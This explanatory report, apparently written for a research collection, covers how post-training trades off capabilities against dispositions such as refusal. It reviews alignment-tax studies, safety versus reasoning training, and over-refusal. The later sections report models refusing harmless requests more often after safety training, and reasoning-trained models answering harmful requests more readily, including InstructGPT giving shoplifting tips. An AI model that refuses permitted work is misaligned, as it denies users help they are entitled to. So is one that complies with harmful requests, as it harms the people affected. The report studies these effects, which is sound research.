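# Which Capabilities and Dispositions Trade Off Against Each Other Under Fine-Tuning

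## What does it mean for trained traits to trade off?

Developers first train a large language model on an enormous body of writing to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). They then train it to answer questions, follow instructions, refuse dangerous requests and work through hard problems. All training after the text-prediction stage is called post-training, or fine-tuning. It changes one shared network, so training for one trait can unintentionally shift another. Such side effects are still common in 2026. *ACLArena* (2026), a test of models trained in successive stages for tasks such as search and e-commerce, reports that methods which recover one capability often degrade others.

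When fine-tuning improves one trait and worsens another, people usually call it a trade-off. This implies that the gain required the loss, which most experiments can't establish. A model can also get worse at something because the training data were poor or the run went on too long, in which case a better run would have avoided the loss.

### The stages of post-training

Three methods dominate current practice, and *Dr. Post-Training* (2026), a paper on selecting training data, reports experiments with all three. The simplest is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example responses.

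Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses people's judgements to train a model. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) is the classic account, and describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT. About 40 contractors supplied demonstrations for an initial round of supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They also ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt, and those rankings were used to train a second network, the reward model, to give preferred responses higher scores. The language model then generated new responses, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm called PPO made high-scoring responses more probable.

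Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces the reward model with an automatic check, such as whether a final answer matches the known one or whether a program passes its tests. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) defines such a reward as a simple deterministic function of the outcome, usually with only two values. The method spread after its success with the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

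In both kinds of reinforcement learning, the model trains on its own responses, known as on-policy data. SFT examples usually come from other sources and are off-policy, which matters for forgetting.

Reinforcement learning can carry a model a long way from where it began, so developers often subtract a penalty for distance. *DéjàQ* (2026), a paper on generating training problems, gives the usual objective for verifiable rewards, which training tries to make as large as possible:

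$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,r(x,y) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(y|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\big)\right]$$

Here *r* is the reward (1 or 0) for response *y* to prompt *x*, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The second term is the KL divergence, which measures how far the output probabilities of the model in training, π<sub>θ</sub>, have moved from those of a reference model, π<sub>ref</sub>. It is zero when the two agree. If the reference model answers a question "yes" or "no" with equal probability, fine-tuning it to answer "yes" 90% of the time gives a KL divergence of about 0.37, and 99% gives about 0.64. KL divergence measures how far the model has moved but not in which direction, and each measurement covers only the prompts used, so a model can stay close to its original on chat prompts but move far from it on translation.

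Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) restricts how fine-tuning can change a network's weights, the numbers that determine its output. It freezes the original weights and adds a small trainable update, the product of two thin matrices. The update's rank is the number of independent directions along which it can change a weight matrix, so raising the rank loosens the restriction. A 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix has about 16.8 million entries, while a rank-8 update to it has 65,536 trainable numbers and can change it along only eight independent directions.

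### What a model can do and what it tends to do

*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes capabilities, which are what a system can do, from propensities, which are what it tends to do. This report calls propensities "dispositions". Solving an equation is a capability, while refusing, agreeing with the user and admitting ignorance are dispositions, because the model could have responded otherwise.

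More capability helps, or at least does no harm, whereas a disposition can be too strong as well as too weak. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, turn this into a formula. In the standard model of test-taking, the chance of success rises steadily with capability θ and falls with the difficulty *b* of the item, as σ(*a*(θ − *b*)), where σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1 and *a* its steepness. For a disposition they multiply two such curves:

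$$P(\text{success}) \propto \sigma\big(a(\theta - b_l)\big)\,\sigma\big(a(b_u - \theta)\big)$$

Success is likely when θ lies between a lower limit *b<sub>l</sub>* and an upper limit *b<sub>u</sub>*, so the curve is shaped like a hill. As the upper limit goes to infinity, the formula reduces to the one for capabilities. One example offers a choice between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The middle option has the highest average payoff, at $15. A slightly timid model takes the $10 and a reckless one takes the 1% chance, even though both can calculate the averages.

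A shift in disposition may raise one test score and lower another while the model's abilities stay the same. Ouyang and colleagues' results on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, are a clear example. With an ordinary prompt, their largest RLHF model (trained without the pretraining text described below) gave true answers 75.5% of the time, and nearly all of those were informative. When they added an instruction to reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain, true answers rose to 94.4%, but answers that were both true and informative fell to 58.8%. The model's weights were the same in both tests. If fine-tuning had caused the same shift, a careless reader might have mistaken the drop in true and informative answers for a loss of knowledge.

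### Interference needs a control

Call the trained trait A and the trait under observation B. Interference is the score on B of a model trained for A, minus the score on B of a suitable control:

$$I_{A \to B} = B(\text{model trained for } A) - B(\text{control})$$

If higher scores on B are better, a negative value is harmful interference. This measurement depends on choosing a suitable control. The ideal control starts from the same checkpoint (a saved state of the model) and receives the same amount of similar training, but without the push towards A. The original model, without fine-tuning, is a weaker control because any fine-tuning may disturb B.

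How much InstructGPT lost on DROP, a reading test that often requires arithmetic, depends on which model it is compared with. Without worked examples in the prompt, it scored 15.2, about twelve points below GPT-3's 27.5 but about half a point below the 15.8 of a model that Ouyang and colleagues had trained by SFT alone. Both comparisons are legitimate. The first gives the loss from the whole training procedure, while the second is closer to the loss from adding reinforcement learning. The second is still imperfect because the reinforcement learning began from a different supervised checkpoint, trained for two passes over the demonstrations instead of sixteen. The section on reliable measurement discusses how to choose between controls.

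### When a loss is a trade-off

Suppose a laboratory has four checkpoints of one model and tests each for safety and for mathematics. The numbers are invented.

| Checkpoint | Harmful requests refused | Mathematics problems solved | Beaten on both by |
|---|---|---|---|
| P (before safety training) | 60% | 80% | none |
| Q | 80% | 74% | none |
| R | 75% | 70% | Q |
| S | 92% | 61% | none |

On a plot with refusals on the horizontal axis and mathematics on the vertical axis, runs P, Q and S form a line that slopes down to the right, and R lies below it. That line is the trade-off frontier, or Pareto frontier. Judging only from these four runs, improving one score from any point on the line lowers the other.

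If the laboratory had produced only P and R, it would have reported that safety training lowers mathematics scores by ten points. The drop is real, and it is interference if P is a fair control. But Q both refuses more harmful requests and solves more problems than R, so at least four of the ten points were avoidable. The remaining six points, the gap between P and Q, would also prove avoidable if someone trained a fifth checkpoint that refused 82% of harmful requests and solved 81% of the problems. That checkpoint would beat both P and Q, leaving only S beside it on the frontier.

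A fall in B thus proves a trade-off only if no other training run does better on both traits. Researchers can't fully establish this by experiment because they can't try every run. They can show that a serious search found no run beyond the frontier, which is weaker but still useful evidence. Its strength depends on how many data mixes, methods and settings they tried.

### Four causes under one name

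Two traits can trade off when they call for different answers to the same prompt. Ouyang and colleagues reproduce a prompt asking how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught. A useful answer scores best for helpfulness and a refusal scores best for harmlessness, so no response can do both. InstructGPT gave tips. The researchers had prioritized helpfulness in training, though they asked contractors to prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. A larger model or a better algorithm would not remove this conflict. Someone has to decide which answer is right, or find a way to separate the prompts where helpfulness should take priority from those where harmlessness should.

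If a teacher gives marks for both correct and short solutions, pupils may leave out their working to gain easy marks and make more errors as a result, even when every problem has a solution that is both correct and short. Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, found a similar trade-off when they rewarded models for accuracy, conciseness and clarity at once. On a small model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 series, eight of the ten methods they tried for combining the rewards improved conciseness and clarity but reduced accuracy. With the same training procedure on a small Qwen3 model, eight of the ten improved all three. The goals were evidently compatible, so the trade-off came from how the combined reward affected a particular model.

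**Overwriting.** Someone who learns Spanish and then speaks only Italian for two years will find Italian words turning up in their Spanish. This happens because the Spanish went unpractised while something similar took its place, not because the two languages contradict each other. *The Free-Recipe Limit* (2026) similarly distinguishes forgetting, which depends on the order of training, from conflict, which arises when training data call for different responses to the same inputs. Its experiments suggest that the two behave differently. Mixing the lessons worked better than teaching them in separate blocks when they were compatible, but worse when they conflicted. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) further distinguishes the complete loss of an old behaviour from gradual drift in one that survives.

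Two traits may trade off because of a **shortage of capacity**: a small model, or a LoRA update of very low rank, may lack the room to hold both at full strength. Many people have this in mind when they say that safety makes a model less intelligent, and some researchers have tried to formalize the idea as an alignment tax rate, discussed below with the evidence on capacity. One can test this explanation by adding parameters or raising the rank, which should shrink the trade-off if capacity is the cause. If changing only the order of training removes the trade-off, the model had enough capacity for both traits.

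These causes can operate together, and a single pair of before-and-after scores cannot tell them apart.

### The alignment tax, 2021 to 2023

Researchers first studied these trade-offs as an "alignment tax", the capability a model loses when trained for safety or human preferences. The models in these early studies are long out of date, and this report includes them only as history. Later sections present the current evidence.

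In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) at Anthropic investigated whether aligned models might be weaker than raw ones. They used a mild intervention, a prompt of fourteen invented conversations in which an assistant is polite, helpful and accurate. On two programming tests, the prompt made small models markedly worse but improved the two largest, with 13 and 52 billion parameters. On Lambada, a test of predicting a passage's last word, the prompt slightly lowered scores at every model size, as did fine-tuning a model to behave as if the prompt were present. That drop deserves little weight, because trivial formatting changes moved Lambada scores far more than the prompt did. Askell, Bai and colleagues also warned that heavier interventions might well reduce performance more.

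RLHF was a heavier intervention. Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, but the first versions did worse than GPT-3 on standard tests. Ouyang and colleagues worried that such losses would give people a reason to use unaligned models. To reduce these losses, they mixed updates on text from GPT-3's original training data into reinforcement learning, with eight times as many text examples as reinforcement learning episodes. The scores below are for the largest models, with a few solved examples in the prompt.

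| Test | GPT-3 | SFT only | RLHF | RLHF with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (reading) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (reading and arithmetic) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

The mixing restored SQuADv2 completely, raised HellaSwag above its starting point and recovered much of the other two. Contractors liked the resulting model about as well as the one trained without mixing. Plain RLHF had therefore lowered reading comprehension by eighteen points with almost no benefit. Overwriting fits these results better than a lack of capacity does, because the network evidently had room for both traits.

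When Ouyang and colleagues instead raised the KL penalty to a hundred times the default on a 1.3-billion-parameter model, the reward fell sharply and the reading scores still did not recover. The penalty held the model near its old behaviour on customers' prompts, which apparently did little to preserve skills that those prompts seldom required.

Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, compared remedies by how well they traded off reward against retained ability. They trained OpenLLaMA-3B, a small open model, on preferences for helpful and harmless answers. As its reward rose, translation and reading comprehension kept falling, while common sense improved at first and then declined. Stopping early, penalising changes to the weights, using LoRA and training the model to match its former outputs each preserved some ability but gave up some reward. Averaging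 the weights from before and after RLHF, a much cruder method, gave the best trade-off, and they could adjust the mixing ratio without further training.

A refined version, with separate ratios for three blocks of layers, also worked on Zephyr-7B-β, a finished chat model that others had released. Its win rate on a chat benchmark judged by GPT-4 rose from 8.1% to 9.3%, its reading comprehension score from 37.5 to 38.9, and its translation score from 36.6 to 37.2. Its common sense score rose by 0.2 points, which could easily be noise. None of the scores fell, so the released Zephyr had not been on the frontier, and at least part of its earlier loss was not necessary to make it a better assistant.

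## Do safety and reasoning training damage each other?

A reasoning model writes a chain of thought before it answers. Developers usually teach reasoning and safety in separate stages of post-training, so either stage may damage what the other built. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu et al., 2025) found that reasoning training made models less safe and safety training made them worse at reasoning, and concluded that the trade-off seemed unavoidable. Later experiments have removed most of the loss in reasoning by changing the training data or method.

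Huang and colleagues started from s1.1-32B, a Qwen chat model that other researchers had fine-tuned on worked reasoning. They applied SFT to all its weights, with five passes over 1,000 harmful requests paired with safe responses. They trained one version on their own dataset, DirectRefusal, in which a short, fixed thought precedes every refusal. They trained the other on responses with long reasoning about safety, from the dataset that Jiang, Xu and colleagues introduced in *SafeChain* (2025). The harmful score is the percentage of a model's answers to 1,000 dangerous prompts that an automatic classifier judged harmful.

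| Model | AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | GPQA (graduate science) | MATH-500 (mathematics) | Average | Harmful score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen chat model | 16.67 | 40.40 | 65.20 | 40.76 | 16.7 |
| After reasoning training | 40.00 | 58.59 | 91.60 | 63.40 | 60.4 |
| Then DirectRefusal | 13.33 | 35.35 | 48.80 | 32.49 | 0.8 |
| Then SafeChain data | 30.00 | 51.52 | 87.40 | 56.31 | 30.8 |

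Reasoning training more than tripled the harmful score. DirectRefusal then almost eliminated harmful answers but lowered accuracy by 31 points, leaving the model less accurate than it was before reasoning training. Training on the SafeChain data halved the harmful score and lowered accuracy by seven points.

### What the refusal data taught

DirectRefusal contains a thousand examples of thinking briefly and then stopping. A model could learn from them to think less about everything, including mathematics. Huang and colleagues didn't train a control on harmless questions with equally short thoughts, so we can't tell the effect of learning to refuse from the effect of learning to stop thinking. Shorter thinking may not be the whole explanation, since the original chat model scored higher without any reasoning training.

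Huang and colleagues repeated the test on two more reasoning models built from the same Qwen model, using only GPQA. DirectRefusal lowered each model's accuracy by about 15 points. The SafeChain data lowered DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's accuracy by only 1.01 points, or two questions out of 198. A larger model from the same DeepSeek family had written the SafeChain responses, and Huang and colleagues suggest that familiar data do less damage. They also point out that the harmful score fell only from 50.7 to 42.1, so the small loss in accuracy came with only a small gain in safety.

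The other model, LIMO, doesn't fit the idea of a trade-off well. It lost eight points on GPQA after training on SafeChain data but became no safer, as its harmful score went from 29.5 to 30.5.

### The conflicting SafeChain result

Jiang and colleagues reported that their training data improved safety while preserving reasoning. They gave 50,000 prompts to a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model, collected five responses to each, and kept the roughly 40,000 prompts for which a classifier judged all five responses safe. More than half of these prompts are harmless, so the training includes plenty of ordinary helpful reasoning, whereas Huang and colleagues used only harmful prompts.

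In the study's control, GPT-3.5 answered the same 40,000 prompts without a chain of thought. Training DeepSeek's R1-7B on these answers raised its rate of safe responses on StrongReject, a set of forbidden requests, from 36.4% to 95.2%, but cut its score on the programming test LiveCodeBench from 39.3% to 14.5%. Training on the SafeChain responses raised the safe-response rate to only 53.4% but left the LiveCodeBench score at 39.6%. The prompts were identical, so the difference must come from the responses.

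Jiang and colleagues also found gains on some reasoning tests, but these look doubtful. Their R1-8B model rose from 45.1% to 54.9% on HumanEval, another programming test. When Fu, Yu and colleagues repeated the training on a model of the same family and size, it scored 81.7% both before and after (*Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, 2026). The earlier gain is probably partly due to how the programs were scored. On MATH-500, scores fell in both studies, by 3.4 points in the first and 5.9 in the second.

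The two original papers therefore disagree less than their titles suggest. Training on SafeChain data usually does modest damage to reasoning, but it leaves the model far less safe than training on blunt refusals does.

### Safety data in the model's own words

When a safe response is very different from what the model would have written, SFT also changes the model's wording, format and the length of its reasoning. On this account, the damage comes from that mismatch, and learning to refuse does little harm in itself.

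Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, tested the idea by asking the target model to rewrite the safety data before training. The model rephrased each thought and each answer separately. A filter restored the original text when a rewrite exceeded 5,000 tokens or commented on the task instead of doing it.

| Model and training on DirectRefusal | Reasoning average | Safe responses |
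|---|---|---|
| s1.1-7B, before | 57.8 | 38.3% |
| Original text | 18.5 | 99.5% |
| Rewritten text | 48.7 | 96.3% |
| s1.1-32B, before | 68.4 | 27.6% |
| Original text | 47.0 | 97.0% |
| Rewritten text | 60.1 | 93.9% |

Rewriting recovered 30 of the 39 points the smaller model had lost and 13 of the 21 the larger one had lost. It helped much less with STAR-1, a dataset whose responses reason from written safety policies. Training on the original STAR-1 text lowered the smaller model's average to 40.7, and rewriting raised it only to 44.1. Either the rewriting left most of the mismatch in place or something else caused that loss.

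Xie and colleagues then raised the rewritten share of a 600-example set from none to all, and accuracy rose from 29.0% to 66.4%. When they instead increased the number of unrewritten examples from 100 to 600, accuracy fell from 56.6% to 16.4%. Both series appear to include a run with 600 unrewritten examples, but its accuracy is 29.0% in one and 16.4% in the other, so individual figures from these runs are rough. Still, accuracy was clearly lower with more unrewritten examples in both series.

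Much of that training data may be unnecessary. Ten examples from DirectRefusal raised the smaller model's safe responses from 38.3% to 89.3%, so the model presumably already had the disposition to refuse. The other 990 examples added ten points of safety but gave the model many more chances to copy a style unlike its own.

The reasoning scores need careful interpretation because the tests allowed only 5,000 tokens for thought and answer together, so the scores depend on brevity as well as ability. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, s1.1-7B scored 28.7% before any safety training, half the 57.4% of the corresponding Qwen chat model. It may often have run out of tokens before finishing its answer.

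One run improved both safety and reasoning. Xie and colleagues trained s1.1-7B on the rewritten data with a rank-16 LoRA update on top of compressed weights. Safe responses rose to 98.7% and the reasoning average rose to 59.2. The same settings with unrewritten data left the scores on three safety tests unchanged, which suggests that training barely changed the model, so comparing the two runs is weak evidence about the effect of rewriting. The section on capacity covers even smaller updates, of rank 1.

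### Training on what the model writes now

Rewritten data are still a fixed text. Fu and colleagues argue that this is a second source of damage, and their method, OPSA, trains the model on responses that it generates during training. It uses two copies of the model:

1. The student receives a prompt and writes a response.
2. The teacher, a frozen copy of the original model, receives the same prompt with an added instruction. For harmful prompts the instruction encourages refusal, and for harmless ones it encourages help.
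3. At each token of the student's response, training moves the student's probabilities for the next token towards the teacher's, by reducing the KL divergence between them.

The student never sees the instruction, so it has to learn to produce the behaviour without it. Where the two copies already agree, there is almost nothing to correct. On harmful prompts they disagree most in the first ten tokens, where openings such as "Sure" or "Here" lead the model to comply. SFT gives those tokens no more weight than any of the hundreds that follow.

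The comparison covers five models and three training methods, all using prompts from the SafeChain dataset. The second method, ThinkSafe, is ordinary SFT on responses that the model itself wrote beforehand. The reasoning score is the average of five tests in mathematics, science and programming. Both harmful answers and refusals of harmless requests lower the safety score.

| Reasoning average | Before | SafeChain responses | Own responses, fixed (ThinkSafe) | Own responses, on-policy (OPSA) |
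|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 51.7 | 39.1 | 44.3 | 48.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 71.4 | 66.3 | 67.8 | 72.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.0 | 84.3 | 83.3 | 86.6 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 61.2 | 59.8 | 57.6 | 60.9 |
| R1-Distill-8B | 73.0 | 69.5 | 71.1 | 71.8 |
| **Mean of the five** | 68.3 | 63.8 | 64.8 | 67.9 |
| **Mean safety score** | 67.2 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 89.7 |

Training on SafeChain responses lowers reasoning scores by an average of 4.5 points, while OPSA lowers them by only 0.4 and makes the models safer. If safety and reasoning traded off against each other, OPSA should have caused the larger drop.

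After OPSA, all five models still scored lower than before on both mathematics tests, and the smallest fell from 75.7% to 64.1% on MATH-500. The averages for Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B don't show this drop because their programming scores rose. The improvement over ThinkSafe can't be attributed to the on-policy data alone, because OPSA also replaces a single correct token with the teacher's full set of probabilities, which is a richer signal, and the experiment changes both together.

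### Safety by reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning (RL) is on-policy by design. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used it to train three distilled DeepSeek models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters, after a short round of SFT on 100 safety prompts. The rewards came from GPT-4o, which graded each response to a harmful request on four points: whether the thought assessed the request's safety, whether the whole response was free of harmful content, whether the thought and answer agreed, and whether the answer offered something useful. These rewards are a language model's judgements rather than deterministic checks, although the method is named for verifiable rewards.

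To protect reasoning, Sun and colleagues mixed mathematics, programming and other problems into the training. They also altered the updates. Each step has a gradient for safety, *g<sub>s</sub>*, and one for reasoning, *g<sub>r</sub>*, which are the directions of change that would improve each objective fastest. If their inner product is negative, a small step for safety makes reasoning worse. The method then removes the conflicting part of the safety gradient:

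$$\tilde{g}_s = g_s - \frac{\min(0, \langle g_s, g_r\rangle)}{\|g_r\|^2}\, g_r$$

If reasoning improves to the east and safety to the north-west, the corrected safety step goes due north, leaving out the westward movement that would harm reasoning. This is guaranteed to preserve reasoning only for small steps and only on the kinds of problem in the training mix.

Average scores across mathematics, programming and knowledge tests changed little, going from 45.94 to 47.39 on the smallest model, from 65.50 to 64.82 on the middle one and from 73.35 to 73.84 on the largest. The middle model's average safety score rose from 44.0 to 92.8, but its LiveCodeBench score fell from 39.8% to 33.7%, a much larger drop than the one in its general average.

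The gradient correction accounted for only part of this. Without the correction, the middle model scored 2.5 points lower on MATH-500 and 1.2 lower on LiveCodeBench. Without the reasoning problems, it scored 2.5 and 3.6 points lower. Plain RL with a single safe-or-unsafe reward also did fairly well. The three models lost an average of 1.7, 3.8 and 0.9 points under it.

SFT on STAR-1 lowered these models' scores by 2.5 to 4.7 points, far less than the 17 points that s1.1-7B lost with the same dataset in Xie and colleagues' experiments. The tests and limits differed, so the results aren't directly comparable, but the size of a safety tax evidently depends on both the model and the dataset. Sun and colleagues also left over-refusal largely unsolved. Even with harmless prompts in the training data, the middle model refused 22% of harmless requests, up from 4.7%, which the next section discusses.

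### Does learning to reason make a model less safe?

The rise in the harmful score from 16.7 to 60.4 came from SFT on reasoning examples that weren't meant to teach anything harmful. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, looked for the same effect with 10,000 harmless examples of mathematics, programming and general reasoning. Harmful answers rose from 10.0% to 20.3% on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and from 13.3% to 25.3% on a 7-billion-parameter one, while reasoning scores hardly changed.

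The effect doesn't always appear. Zhu and colleagues count a case only if safety falls while reasoning holds steady or improves. Two runs on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model didn't meet this criterion, and neither did runs on small models from Google and Mistral or a run on the 3-billion-parameter Qwen with a different mathematics dataset. Some of these runs were excluded because reasoning got worse, so safety may still have fallen in them.

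Where the effect did appear, reasoning training had changed the models' disposition to refuse harmful requests but left their ability to recognise them intact. Zhu and colleagues trained simple classifiers called probes on the models' internal activations. After the reasoning training, one probe could still separate harmful from harmless requests with 98% accuracy. A second probe, which had predicted whether the model would refuse, became no better than always guessing the more common outcome.

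Some of the danger comes from thinking itself, whatever the training. When Jiang and colleagues forced R1-7B to begin with an empty thought, its rate of safe responses on StrongReject rose from 36.4% to 99.7%, with no change to its weights. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) found that switching thinking on in Qwen3 models raised the rate of unsafe answers at all four sizes they tested, by between 1.7 and 9.1 percentage points. However, more thinking can also make a model safer. When Jiang and colleagues forced R1-7B to think for longer than usual, its rate of safe responses rose slightly, to 42.2%.

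### Reinforcement learning on checkable problems

If off-policy SFT is to blame, RL on problems with checkable answers should teach reasoning with less damage to safety. In *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) used five sets of harmful prompts to compare fine-tuned models with the models they were trained from. On average, the rate of harmful answers fell by 3.2 points after RL with verifiable rewards and rose by 24.8 points after SFT.

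They support the result with a theorem. Suppose that a model can respond to a prompt in several ways *r*, each with a chance of success *g(r)* and a chance of being safe *s(r)*. The best policy under a KL penalty of strength β multiplies the original probability of each way by *w(r)* = exp(*g(r)*/β) and rescales the total to one. The average safety then changes by

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(s, w)}{\mathbb{E}[w]}$$

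with both terms taken under the original model. If success and safety are unrelated, the covariance is zero and safety stays the same. The argument treats every prompt separately, however, so it can't say whether training on mathematics spills over into answers about weapons. That is the question that matters here.

The averages also make the experiments look more decisive than they are. The comparison at 32 billion parameters, where all three fine-tuned models had the same starting point, illustrates this.

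| Model | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | Harmful answers on BeaverTails prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 81.6 | 13.3 | 9.9% |
| RL with verifiable rewards | 82.2 | 16.7 | 15.7% |
| SFT (OpenThinker-32B) | 93.2 | 60.0 | 27.5% |
| SFT (s1.1-32B) | 91.6 | 53.3 | 50.3% |

The RL model stayed safer than the two SFT models, but it had learned very little. It solved one more AIME problem out of 30 than it had before training, a gain well within the sampling error discussed in the section on measurement. It also became less safe than its starting point on this largest set of harmful prompts.

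RL did produce large gains elsewhere, raising Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 63.6% to 80.2% on MATH-500 while its rate of harmful answers to BeaverTails prompts fell from 62.6% to 52.6%. But this was a base model that already answered most dangerous questions, so RL had little safety training to damage. In a second RL version of the same model, the harmful-answer rate fell further, to 38.0%, and these two results lower the overall average. The rate rose in all four of the other RL models, by 0.6 to 5.8 points. Cho and colleagues have good evidence that RL does less damage than SFT as people have applied the two, but they haven't shown that a well-aligned model can learn to reason much better through RL and stay equally safe.

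Results on OLMo 3, a family of open models with published training stages, are mixed as well. Latif and colleagues tested versions trained with RL directly from the base model. On one set of harmful prompts, the base model gave unsafe answers 39.0% of the time, compared with 35.1% after RL on mathematics and 25.7% after RL on code. On a second set, the mathematics version gave unsafe answers more often than the base model (39.2% compared with 35.4%).

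### When safety survives later training

Most of this evidence concerns chat models that should refuse a request. An agent, which acts through software tools, can do harm while carrying out a legitimate request, for instance by guessing a patient's new dose instead of asking for it. In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, Plaut (2026) studied such cases with four open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. The models were tested on ToolEmu, a set of 144 simulated tasks scored separately for safety and helpfulness, each from 0 to 3. Plaut trained them with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of preferred responses relative to rejected ones without a separate reward model.

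Plaut trained some models for safety and then for helpfulness, and measured how much of the safety survived:

$$\text{persistence} = \frac{\text{Safety}(S \to H) - \text{Safety}(H)}{\text{Safety}(S) - \text{Safety}(H)}$$

*S* stands for safety training, *H* for helpfulness training and the arrow for their order. A value of 1 means that the later stage did no damage, and 0 means that it completely undid the earlier one. The average for safety was 0.84 when helpfulness training came second. When the order was reversed, the figure for helpfulness was between 0.04 and 0.11, so safety training removed nearly all the effect of the earlier helpfulness training. The later stage evidently doesn't always override the earlier one, which complicates the general account of forgetting given later in this report.

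Another possible explanation is that the helpfulness training was weak, which Plaut considers unlikely but can't exclude. One evaluator gave the original models between 2.2 and 2.7 out of 3 for helpfulness, which left limited room to show that the training worked.

Across all the training runs, gains in safety went with losses in helpfulness, and a straight line explained 77% of the variation. Training for both together only produced another point on that line. Yet the two goals are compatible on these tasks, because an agent that looks up the missing information before acting can earn full marks on both. GPT-5.1 scored 2.60 for helpfulness and 2.51 for safety. The line describes the results of DPO on these data, and the joint training used far fewer examples.

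### Which combinations do the damage

Reasoning declines most after full-weight SFT on many short refusals that the target model would not have written. Training on long safety reasoning from a related model harms reasoning less but may also improve safety less. Rewriting the data, training on the model's current responses and mixing in reasoning problems each reduce the loss, and for models of about 7 billion parameters or more, the best recipes bring the average loss close to zero. Small models still get worse at reasoning, and particular skills such as competition programming still decline.

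Reasoning training can also damage safety. The clearest risk comes from SFT on another model's reasoning, even when the data are harmless. RL on checkable problems seems to do less damage, but none of these studies compares the two methods at equal gains in reasoning, so it is unclear whether RL protects safety or just changed the models less.

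## Does refusing harmful requests cost help with harmless ones?

A model trained to refuse dangerous requests may also refuse harmless ones that sound similar, such as a question about how to kill a stuck computer process. Researchers call this over-refusal. In Sun and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model, over-refusal rose from 4.7% to 22%, while reasoning barely declined. Such a rise can mean the model has become worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, or that it now refuses on weaker signs of harm.

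### Discrimination and threshold

Signal detection theory, a standard account of yes-or-no decisions under uncertainty, separates these two possibilities. *Sensitivity or Criterion* (2026) applies the theory's simplest form to the question of when a model should act. Applied to refusals, this form says that a model refuses whenever a request's apparent harmfulness passes a threshold. It assumes that apparent harmfulness follows a bell curve for harmless requests and another for harmful ones, and that the two curves overlap and have equal width. Discrimination, written *d′*, is the distance between the centres of the curves, measured in standard deviations. The criterion, *c*, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the centres, and a lower value means more refusals.

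Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, estimate both quantities from a model's refusals:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,\big[z(H) + z(F)\big]$$

*H* is the share of harmful requests that the model refuses, and *F* is the share of harmless requests that it refuses. The function *z* converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so *z*(50%) is 0 and *z*(84%) is about 1.

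Suppose three models each receive 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. The numbers are invented.

| Model | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | Total mistakes | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 84 | 16 | 32 | 2 | 0 |
| B (A with a lower threshold) | 93 | 31 | 38 | 2 | −0.5 |
| C (better discrimination) | 93 | 7 | 14 | 3 | 0 |

Model B answers nine fewer harmful prompts than A but refuses 15 more harmless ones. Model C answers as few harmful prompts as B and refuses fewer harmless ones than A. A developer who tested only harmful prompts would rate B and C equally.

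We can roughly apply the same arithmetic to Sun and colleagues' result if we treat their safety score as the percentage of harmful requests refused. Training raised *d′* from about 1.5 to 2.2 and lowered *c* from about 0.9 to −0.3, so the model became better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones and more prone to refuse overall. If discrimination had improved this much but over-refusal had stayed at its old rate of 4.7%, the model would have refused about 71% of harmful requests, compared with 44% before training and 93% after. By this estimate, more than half of the safety gain could have been achieved without refusing more harmless requests.

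A developer can also move the threshold without training by changing the system prompt, the instructions placed before a conversation. Gupta and Tanwisuth gave 13 models the same requests under system prompts with different priorities. The average criterion was 0.30 under prompts that stressed refusing and 0.55 under prompts that stressed answering, and all 13 models shifted in the same direction. At a *d′* of 2.4, close to the average, a model would refuse 82% of harmful requests and 7% of harmless ones under the prompts that stressed refusing, compared with 74% and 4% under those that stressed answering. More explicit instructions also lowered the criterion, but *d′* stayed between 2.35 and 2.41.

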